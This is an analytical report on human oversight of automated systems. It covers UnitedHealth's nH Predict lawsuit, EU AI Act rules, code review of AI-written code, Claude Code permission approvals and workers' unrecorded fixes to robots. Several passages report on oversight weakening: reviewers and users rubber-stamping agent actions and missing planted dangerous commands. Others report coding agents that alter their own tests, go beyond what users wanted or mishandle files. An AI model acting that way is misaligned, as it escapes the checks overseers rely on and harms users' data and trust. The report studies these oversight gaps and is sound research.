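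Some of the burden of the learning fell on workers who had no say in it. They walked across a very large building and back because of errors that their managers had recognised and let pass. The lesson also may not have carried over to later software, since overreaction to small changes is among the main complaints about the system Amazon is testing in 2026.

Letting a plan fail also gives the engineers limited evidence. They learn that parcels were late, but not that a conveyor had jammed or that two of the people on the list were new. Amazon could have asked Shobe's team to write down, before each plan ran, what they would have changed and why. This would have taken about a minute of typing, and Amazon would have had a prediction of the failure as well as the failure itself. Researchers have since shown with a packing algorithm that predicting where workers will depart from a plan can help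 improve it.

A late parcel is tolerable if leaving the software's mistake uncorrected helps improve the software. Leaving a mistake uncorrected would be much harder to defend when the software is forecasting how long a patient needs care.

### A forecast with a target attached

nH Predict is an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, and makes its estimates by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, cites reporting by the health news site STAT on naviHealth's internal documents. These reportedly set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the days that the algorithm projected. Staff who missed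 the target risked discipline.

A one per cent margin on a 20-day forecast is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, a nurse could not add even one day to such a stay without missing it. If it applied to the average across her caseload, ten patients with 20-day forecasts would give her two spare days in total, so one patient who needed an extra week would make her miss the target unless others went home early.

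UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict algorithm decides anyone's coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses, physical therapists and similar staff, deal with patients and facilities and may approve care but not refuse it. Coordinators who cannot tell whether care is medically necessary refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all of them doctors. Only the medical directors can deny coverage, and UnitedHealth says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

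The memorandum also states that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay, although they make the final choice. At each review, the coordinator either authorises more days or sends the case to a doctor. So the forecast can affect which cases a doctor sees, and when, even if no doctor looks at the forecast itself.

Both sides' central claims could therefore be true. Suppose 100 patients reach their review dates. A coordinator with no target refers ten of them to a doctor, who refuses cover for four. Of the same 100, a coordinator who will miss her target if stays run long refers 30, and the doctor refuses cover for ten. A doctor, not the algorithm, made every refusal, using the same criteria, but the target led to six more people losing their cover. Finding out whether anything like this happened at naviHealth would require its records on referrals and discipline.

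The best-known figure in the dispute is weak evidence of how often the algorithm is wrong. The families suing UnitedHealth allege that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients challenged were reversed, and many people online treat this as a 90 per cent error rate for the algorithm. But the families also allege that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with 9,980 cases that nobody re-examined. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Potter also reports that patients won more than 80 per cent of appeals against private Medicare insurers in general in 2023, so a high reversal rate is not unique to nH Predict.

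The lawsuit began in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of it, because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws the families had relied on. He let two contract claims continue, both based on UnitedHealth's written statement to its customers that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

In the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins required UnitedHealth to hand over much of what an outsider would need to test its account. The required documents include those on whether naviHealth designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how its internal AI Review Board supervised the tool, and how the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care are evaluated, paid and disciplined. UnitedHealth does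 not have to disclose the source code, but the code is less important for judging oversight because a coordinator's freedom to disagree with the tool depends far more on her target.

Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the contractor naviHealth and the algorithm nH Predict in 2019. The company adopted both at the same time, so one cannot tell from the increase which was responsible.

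No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group (2026) denies liability and points out that the court has not certified a class, so the families cannot yet sue on behalf of other customers. Three days earlier, Elkins had allowed the company to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. In May, Elkins (2026) had scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) then moved one deadline and required the parties to propose changes to others, so the trial may come later.

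### What European law requires

UnitedHealth's customers can sue over the lack of human decisions because the company happened to promise them. The European Union instead requires human oversight by law for systems that its AI Act classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Under the article, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system. Article 26 requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

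These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most high-risk systems, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment.

Even then, the high-risk rules will not cover some workplace software. The high-risk category includes systems for hiring, promoting, dismissing or monitoring workers, and systems that allocate tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits. A program that counts parcels and moves whoever is available might not count as high-risk. If Amazon brought its staffing software to Europe and answered the complaint about the tall man and the older woman by adding data on each worker's speed, the software would probably become high-risk. To avoid that, an employer might leave out the context that its managers say is missing.

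Hard enforcement of a high-risk system's plans would be difficult to reconcile with Article 14 if nobody could reject a plan. But the article does not require the manager on the floor to have that power. An employer could plausibly give it to a central team like the one in Tempe, whose members have the authority to stop the software but can't see the lorries in the yard.

The EU AI Act leaves a bigger gap on performance targets. An employer could let nurses reject a software forecast and still set targets that penalize them for doing so. A regulator could reasonably argue that these nurses lack the "authority" and "support" that Article 26 requires, but the Act does not explicitly prohibit disciplining people for overrides.

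The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work through digital platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Staff who oversee automated decisions must have the authority to override them, and the directive protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for carrying out that oversight. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of important decisions, and the platform has two weeks to reply.

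Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier usually can't rely on these rules against a private company until the national law is in force. The directive also wouldn't help a warehouse picker who is a regular Amazon employee, even if software directs her work just as closely.

### Green's objection to relying on overseers

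Rules like these assume that a person with enough authority and training can catch a system's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by public bodies, and concluded that the evidence does not support this assumption. People often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often choose the wrong cases.

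Green's second point is that an overseer who cannot do the job gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a tool it would otherwise have to reject by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, as a hospital could blame Doctorow's radiologists. On this view, the oversight rule does harm because it makes a flawed system look acceptable without correcting its flaws.

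He wrote about governments, but his argument also applies to companies. When critics object to their software, Amazon says that managers make the decisions and UnitedHealth says that doctors do. Both statements may be accurate, but they don't show how often those managers and doctors disagree with the software, or what happens to them when they do.

One reply is that people's ability to oversee a system depends heavily on whether they can see its errors. Amazon's managers noticed a problem because they could see parcels circling the building. A nurse who sends a patient home on day 17 never sees how he would have done with another week of care, so she gets little chance to learn when the forecast is wrong. Green's evidence is a strong reason to doubt oversight when errors are hidden in this way, but a weaker reason to stop warehouse managers from switching the software off.

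Green fears that the claim "a human decides" will protect companies from scrutiny. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, it has done nearly the opposite. The surviving claims rest on that promise, so the company must now produce records of how it evaluated and disciplined its staff. Without any promise or rule about human decisions, the families would have had much less to enforce. A legal duty could give the same leverage to people whose insurer or employer promised nothing.

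Scrutiny after the fact may improve the next system, but it can take years and is a poor substitute for an overseer who can act in time. The families sued in 2023 over care that several of them had needed the year before, and a trial is unlikely before the end of 2027. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and he died before the suit began.

Green does not want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. Defenders of Article 14 could accept the requirement for evidence without changing the text, since the Act already requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could ask an employer how many planted errors its reviewers caught, how long they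 had for each case, and whether anyone had lost pay or been disciplined for overriding the system.

The remaining disagreement is over what to do with a system whose overseers fail such a test. Green would keep it out of use until its owner could justify it on other grounds. An employer would probably offer more training, but training did little for the pickers at DuPont who already knew the safe method and had no time to use it.

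## Records of code review in software teams

Software teams keep fuller records of human oversight than most employers do. When a programmer approves or rejects a change that an AI system has written, the team's software stores her name, the time, her decision and any comments. Researchers have to use indirect evidence, such as how often she comments, to judge how carefully she read the code.

### How a change reaches users

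A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software over many steps with little human input. Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to let customers pay with gift vouchers. The agent reads the existing code, edits several files and tests its work, stopping to ask her permission before some commands. When it finishes, it opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code that needs approval before anyone merges it into the main version. Automated tests run on the pull request. Someone other than the author then does a code review, reading the change and approving it, commenting on it or asking for corrections. After approval, a team member merges the change, and customers get it in the next release.

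Code review is the main human check on what agents produce, because the reviewer may be the first person to think about the code and nobody else has to look at it before customers use it. A programmer who writes code by hand has at least read it herself before the review.

Some companies now produce most of their code this way. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 per cent of the company's new code, up from 50 per cent the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's engineers still have to approve that code. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, had stated in a securities filing that month that its AI wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. Neither percentage measures how much of the code a person read.

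### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

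By April 2026 active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. The company's own measure of output, which counts only merged requests and includes engineers who produced none, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. The order had little effect by itself. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI tools and kept growing with use. Because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, He and colleagues are more confident that AI raised output than they are about the size of the increase. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which is less than the total increase observed.

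The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that staff did not meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces.

Pull requests across the whole company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company also began using AI tools as reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
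|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The company later had about 310 pull requests for every 100 at the start, so a percentage could fall while the number behind it rose. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. Reviewers as a group were therefore probably doing more close work, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while her approvals without comment doubled. Comments are a rough measure of depth, since some are trivial and a reviewer may read for an hour before approving without comment.

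He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merge. This is elapsed time, including nights and waiting, so it doesn't mean that reviewers spent longer reading. The AI-labelled changes also drew about 9 per cent more human comments and were no less likely than other changes to get a human review. Scrutiny fell across the whole queue, which suggests that reviewers were short of time rather than more trusting of AI-written code.

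Quality held up on the available measures. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. But with fewer people looking for faults, some could have gone unnoticed, and a security hole that nobody has found does not lead to a revert.

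He and colleagues studied only one company, which set no limit on what its developers could spend on AI. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers in those firms seem to have pushed back more. When reviewers are short of time, a firm can let the review queue grow or let changes skip it. The company in He and colleagues' study let the queue grow, then let many changes skip it. Among its merged changes with a written human comment, the slowest tenth once took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, after many changes had begun skipping the queue.

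### What ten hours of review can cover

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week. She can spend 20 minutes on each change if she gets 30, but only ten minutes if she gets 60.

If she also reads 400 lines an hour, she gets through 67 lines in ten minutes. The median AI-labelled change at the company after the order was 66 lines long, so she could just finish one of that length, with no time left to run the code or write a comment. The average change was much longer, about 290 lines in April 2026, because a few changes are very long. Reading 60 changes of that average length would take her 43 hours.

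She could spend two minutes on each of 45 minor changes, which would leave 34 minutes for each of the other 15. That is sensible if she can tell which changes are minor before reading them, but she can't rely on length, because a short change to a payment system may be the most dangerous of the week.

Some projects produce far too much code for any such plan. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original was about 535,000 lines long, and the rewrite took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude, or some 48,600 lines a day. At 400 lines an hour, reading each day's code would take about 122 hours, or fifteen people reading for eight hours each without a break. Reading all of it after the rewrite was finished would take one person 33 working weeks.

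Nobody could have supervised that project by reading every line as it appeared. A rewrite is at least unusually well suited to automated testing, because developers can check the new program against the old one, but the gift vouchers have no old version to check against.

### Whether reviewers relax with experience

A reviewer who is short of time can check code less closely even if her attitude hasn't changed. Habituation would change her attitude, so after approving many code changes that turned out fine, she would check the next one less closely even on a quiet day.

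In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025. Approvals rose from 30.1 per cent of reviews in the earlier half of each person's record to 36.8 per cent in the later half. The change was larger between the first and last tenths of people's reviews.

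| Per review | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rates look low because they are calculated per review, not per pull request. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of one in three. If she comments only once before approving, her rate is one in two. Some of the rise could therefore reflect fewer rounds of discussion about changes that reviewers would have approved anyway.

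The effect is small by the usual statistical standard. The standard deviation of individual shifts was 25 percentage points, and the average shift between halves was a quarter of that. About 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, 28 per cent became less so and the rest did not change. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Pull requests probably spend most of that time in a queue, so the increase suggests a growing backlog and is weak evidence of how long reviewers spent reading.

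*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which shares two authors with the first study, examined what the comments said. Because it uses the same data, it also shows the rise in approvals. Reviewers wrote fewer comments over time, but the later ones were about as long, specific and constructive as the earlier ones. This is not quite what one would expect if reviewers had stopped paying attention.

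*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies using this dataset reach opposite conclusions about acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they include. The dataset also ends in July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

### Did the agents simply get better?

The main rival explanation is that the agents' code improved and reviewers rightly trusted it more. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they had no measure of the code's quality, but they give several reasons for favouring habituation.

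Approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approval of agents' work rose. This shows that reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything, but it doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, since better agents would produce the same contrast.

Approval was more closely related to the number of agent reviews a person had done than to the date. If the agent itself improves, new and experienced reviewers should notice at the same time. But reviewers gain experience as the months pass, and half of these reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. Reviewers who assign tasks to the agent may also learn which instructions get good results, and so have better code to approve.

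The third reason is the fall in comments. Yu and colleagues argue that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more often but inspect as closely as before. I don't think the number of comments can show how closely reviewers inspect, because they also comment less when there is less to criticise. In an invented example, a reviewer sees 100 changes at first and another 100 later, and writes one comment for each fault she catches.

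| Per 100 changes | At first | Later, if the agent improved | Later, if she checks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes submitted | 40 | 24 | 40 |
| Faults caught, with a comment on each | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Changes approved | 70 | 82 | 82 |
| Faulty changes approved | 10 | 6 | 22 |

The reviewer's approvals and comments are identical in the last two columns. Only the top and bottom rows differ, and the review log includes neither.

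Yu, Liu and Zhang say the cleanest test is the defect rate after code is merged. Such data can be collected. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked merged changes by agents and people in 182 projects to see which needed fixing. Researchers would still have to link such records to each reviewer's experience.

Defect rates could stay the same even as checking declines. Suppose the agent improves, so that 20 changes in 100 are faulty instead of 40, but the reviewer now catches half of them instead of three-quarters. Ten faulty changes get through in both cases. The team would see steady quality and might not learn that its reviewer was catching a smaller share of faulty changes until it switched to a worse agent.

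A team could test its reviewers directly by planting known faults in a few pull requests, blocking those requests from merging, and comparing how many faults new and experienced reviewers catch. In the example, the reviewer would catch 75 per cent of the faults if only the agent had changed and 45 per cent if only she had changed. The faults would have to resemble an agent's real mistakes, and reviewers would need to know that such tests happen but not when.

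### Permission requests

Coding agents also ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. These requests matter because a command can delete a database without leaving a trace in the code that a reviewer later reads.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97 per cent. Like the claims handler's low override rate, these figures could mean that users check hastily or that most requests are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse some things, but users can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger.

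To find out whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding exercise. Partway through, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Unlike the code review studies, this test used planted faults, and the result is bad enough to matter even if there is considerable doubt about the details. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic was making the case for a product that replaces these requests. The testers were also working in a practice environment where they had nothing to lose. Finally, those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

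Simple fatigue explains the records less well over longer periods. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises an Anthropic analysis of how people use Claude Code. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That may be a better use of attention if users can see the trouble and undo the command.

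Users have also changed their settings to see fewer permission requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about 5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had set it to allow any command, and another 43 per cent had rules with nearly the same effect. These settings are a workaround for the interruptions, but when a command runs without a request, there is no user decision to record.

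More attention would not always help, because some requests are impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make the consequences clear. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script may contain anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working.

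Developers who review code carefully do not always check their agents' actions carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 61 per cent of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

### Replacing the reader

Many engineers would answer that teams have always had other ways to make software safe besides reading every line. Automated tests can check thousands of cases overnight, the last as thoroughly as the first. In a staged release, the team gives a change to a few customers first and can withdraw it if something breaks. AI reviewers can also read code as fast as coding agents produce it.

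The permission data are good evidence for part of this reply. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands shown to testers. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. From mid-August, Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

But the testers set a low standard. In an earlier trial on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, the check missed 17 per cent. It usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. Anthropic said this was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

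Evidence on AI reviewers of code is more mixed. At the company that had ordered twice the output, reverts stayed flat while AI tools took over much of the reviewing, which is encouraging but limited evidence. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers worked with AI-written reviews. The reviews increased the number of minor problems they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved no time. The same paper cites a study of 4,335 pull requests in industry, where developers acted on many of the AI's comments but also complained of faulty and irrelevant ones. In both studies AI assisted human reviewers, so neither shows what happens when it replaces them.

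Adding a second AI reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of faults and their misses are unrelated, 4 per cent of faults get past both, compared with 20 per cent if they miss the same ones. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the coding agent may well misread an instruction in the same way the agent did.

When an agent misreads an instruction, its tests can also contain the mistake. The owner of the online shop wants each gift voucher to work once. The agent takes this to mean once per order and writes both the code and the tests that way. Every test passes, but customers can use the same voucher again on each new order. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) makes the general point that coding agents have to guess at unclear instructions and may alter their own tests.

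In *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) checked agents' work against full written requirements, because isolated tests give only partial evidence that software does what a business needs. They used 43 tasks from large companies' existing programs. The best of 11 set-ups met every requirement in only six tasks (14 per cent). Agents often built the separate parts but failed to connect them. Newer models will probably do better, but a team still needs requirements as detailed as these to check whether they do.

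A staged release would probably not catch the voucher fault either. If the shop takes 50,000 orders a day and gives the change to 1 per cent of customers, about 500 orders a day go through the new code. If one customer in 1,000 tries a used voucher, the fault appears about once every two days, and customers who get the discount have no reason to complain. Staged release works much better for a fault that crashes the checkout.

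Code review also teaches a team how its own program works, which tests do not. Without review, a developer who has to fix an accounting error in the code that handles vouchers may be reading that code for the first time. The developer can ask the AI agent that wrote it for an explanation, but then has to rely on the agent's account of its own mistake.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go through without a human review. It would be reasonable to keep human review for changes that move money, delete data or alter who has access, because their faults can be serious and hard to notice. People can also check an agent's plan before it writes any code. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* reports that this is one of the ways experienced developers already control agents. If a plan for the vouchers included the words "once per order", the shop's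 owner could read it in a minute and object without knowing any programming.

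## Fieldwork, interviews and surveys on unrecorded work

Most of the work that people do to keep an AI system going leaves no record, unlike a code review, which leaves one even when the reviewer barely looks. For example, no database records that a janitor mopped up behind a cleaning robot, and if the floor is dry by the time a manager walks past, it looks as if the robot cleaned it.

Researchers find unrecorded work by spending time beside the people who do it. They can see a robot stop and a worker leave her own task to deal with it, then ask her why she didn't report the incident. Interviews and surveys reach more people, but they don't let researchers watch the work.

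### Patchwork at an airport and a recycling plant

In *Patchwork*, Fox and colleagues (2023) gave that name to this work, the human effort that fills the gap "between what AI purports to do and what it actually accomplishes". They observed and interviewed waste workers at an airport and a recycling facility in the United States during the Covid-19 pandemic, and found them continually calibrating, troubleshooting and repairing the machines. Other publications from the same project describe this work.

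*Stories from the Frontline* (Kang and Fox, 2022) reports on 20 months of fieldwork at an airport with four floor-scrubbing robots fitted with ultraviolet lamps for disinfection. The manufacturer supplied the robots free and used the airport to test early versions of its software. Each robot followed a mapped route, so a new sign in its path could stop it. When passengers walked past on both sides, it might jerk back and forth and continue after they had gone. It also tended to spill water when it stopped, and a wet floor can lead to a fall and a lawsuit.

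Staff cleaned the robots' filters, refilled their tanks and restarted them. They also found that a robot was less likely to break down if they emptied its water tank and removed its scrubbers. It could then finish its route with the lamp on, though it no longer washed the floor. Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) point out that the movement data the robots record could serve as proof that every corner had been sanitised. A robot would probably record the same movements with or without its scrubbers.

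One supervisor had traced some of the wet floors to the route-planning algorithm. It made many turns that seemed unnecessary, which loosened the squeegee that dries the floor, and the loose squeegee left water behind. Somebody had to watch both the route and the squeegee to work that out.

The airport had furloughed most of its 79 janitors at the start of the pandemic, and those working during the study had each taken on two or three extra tasks. One said the robots added ten minutes to the daily routine. If ten janitors each lose ten minutes a shift, the airport loses an hour and forty minutes of cleaning a day, but each janitor's loss is too small for anyone to notice on a timesheet.

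At the recycling facility, two robots used suction to pick out milk jugs, detergent bottles and other valuable plastics. They were meant to work without people, but Moody College of Communication's *Inside Recycling Facilities and the Robots That "Run" Them* reports that a human sorter had to stand beside them nearly all the time to collect what they dropped or missed. The sorters, almost all of them Latina women, checked the robots every ten minutes, or about 48 times in an eight-hour shift, while doing their own sorting. They built their own tools to free rubbish stuck in the machinery. Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) describes how they sorted by hand when a robotic arm jammed, to keep the system from shutting down. Spektor and colleagues report that the facility still ran about one extra day a month to make up for time lost to machine problems.

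The facility's output figures would combine the robots' work with the sorters'. Suppose 100 jugs go past, the robots take 75 and a sorter catches another 20. The facility recovers 95 per cent, and an executive could easily credit the robots with all of it. The sorters said that executives came each month and admired the machines. The sorters' pay had not changed, but they told the researchers they were proud of the work and found it fulfilling.

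The researchers wanted to present the workers' perspective, and their methods suited that aim. At the airport, they held two half-hour workshops with 16 janitors, using comic strips as prompts, including one about a worker trying to fix a broken robot. This approach is useful for learning how people deal with breakdowns, but it gives little indication of how often the robots ran smoothly. The fieldwork also ended in early 2022, and newer robots may need less help.

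### Faults that never reach the people who could fix them

A worker who has dealt with a fault still has to decide whether to report it. At the airport, janitors radioed their supervisors when a robot failed. But the shift manager with the most training on the robots, whom Kang and Fox call Antoni, could not tell when the manufacturer had updated the software or whether it had dealt with the faults his staff had raised. Airport administrators had also given him a checklist of 14 maintenance tasks, but nobody had trained him to do five of them.

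A technician from the manufacturer said that the biggest challenge was getting people used to the equipment. Some janitors wanted an app for sending a robot to a spill, or one person whose only job was to look after the robots.

A worker whose reports go unanswered has good reason to stop making them. Suppose it takes two minutes to mop up a spill and ten to find a supervisor and explain it. She mops, which is right for the passengers. But the manufacturer never hears that its robots spill water at a particular doorway, so its next update won't fix this. The airport may order more robots partly because it receives so few complaints, and every other airport that buys them gets the same fault.

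Workers can also hide a problem by gaming a metric. In an invented example, a warehouse's software flags any gap of more than five minutes between a picker's scans. A picker with a sore back needs to rest for eight minutes, so she keeps one small item in reserve and scans it halfway through. The log shows two acceptable gaps of four minutes, but an observer on the warehouse floor would see her sitting down. Taylor complained that labourers hid how fast they could work, whereas this picker is hiding that she can't keep up. This harms no customer and may save her job, but if most of her colleagues do the same, the warehouse will have records of people working whole shifts without a proper rest, and it may use those records to set the next rate.

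Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, suggests that workers in some low-status fields, such as school teaching, social work and home health care, have to make so many fixes because developers often build AI systems on an oversimplified idea of the work. Roosevelt Forward similarly argues that designers mistake low pay and status for a sign that a job is simple. If this is right, unrecorded fixes prolong the mistake by hiding part of the work, which makes the job look simpler than it is.

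Some repairs do reach developers. Roosevelt Forward also describes government staff who spot mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits, and says developers use this knowledge to improve the models. The essay comes from an advocacy group and gives no figures for how often this happens, but it shows that patchwork can improve a system when somebody collects the corrections.

### A script that made Copilot work

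A workaround may also be the only way to make a general tool useful in a particular office. In *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025) describe one such workaround from the point of view of the university staff member who built it.

The plan was to let non-technical colleagues ask Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, about spending from a staff development fund. But the list of transactions was expected to pass 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, which was more than the model could process at once. The staff member wrote a script that combined and summarised the records, and Copilot could then answer questions about the summaries.

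Dealing with office politics took more effort than the programming. A manager publicly questioned the staff member's job title, and a senior leader insisted that the project cost nothing and go through central approval. The staff member eventually took the project to academics in other faculties. Developing the script in private, outside the university's official systems, hid both Copilot's limits and the work of getting round them.

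That could matter to a colleague who relies on the answers. Suppose the script adds up each department's spending by month. Copilot can give the total for March, but it can't check whether someone claimed the same conference fee twice, because the summary leaves out individual payments. A colleague who doesn't know about the script might ask about duplicate claims and believe that Copilot had checked every payment.

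Lee and colleagues nevertheless see such workarounds as a normal part of introducing AI. They argue that general-purpose models are "unfinished" by design, so people who know the workplace have to complete them. This seems right about the script, since Microsoft could hardly have anticipated how one faculty kept its records, and the university didn't need to wait for Microsoft to change its product. The argument doesn't require secrecy, though, and Lee and colleagues recommend channels through which staff can show their fixes openly. It is also a weaker defence of taking the scrubbers off a robot, because the altered robot stopped doing half its job, whereas the script enabled Copilot to do what the university wanted.

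The account covers one workaround, and the person who built it also interprets the managers' motives. The manager who questioned the job title might explain things differently, perhaps by citing the risks of unofficial software that handles financial records. A single case can show how a workaround stays hidden, but not how many others there are.

### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers can usually rewrite the instructions that their AI tools follow, so they have more control than the airport's janitors. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

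The developers oversaw their agents in four ways. Before giving an agent any task, they could set limits, such as a list of things it must never delete, or write a file that explained the project. They then planned the task with the agent and broke it into small pieces. They could watch the agent as it worked, but rarely did, probably because small tasks finished quickly. Afterwards they reviewed the result, the method they discussed most.

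Code review logs mostly capture checks made during the review itself. A fall in review comments could therefore partly reflect checks that developers now make earlier, while agreeing a plan with the agent. Whether these earlier checks make up for a lighter review depends on how closely the agent keeps to the plan.

The developers had two main difficulties with reviewing. One was that they were unfamiliar with code they had not written. A developer who wanted to make a very small change, such as to a font size, first spent a long time working out the agent's code. Another compared reading the agent's code to reading someone else's handwriting.

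The other difficulty was having to reread the code after every revision, because an agent asked to fix one fault may also change something else. Suppose a reviewer reads a 300-line change and sends it back three times. If she rereads all of it each time, she reads 1,200 lines in total, which takes three hours at 400 lines an hour. Software can highlight the lines that changed since the last round, but a new line can break an unchanged one.

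Many of the developers took shortcuts. They skimmed, treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted the agent when working in an area they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." A log would record a complete review, and researchers could learn only from the interview that the developer was poorly placed to recognise a mistake.

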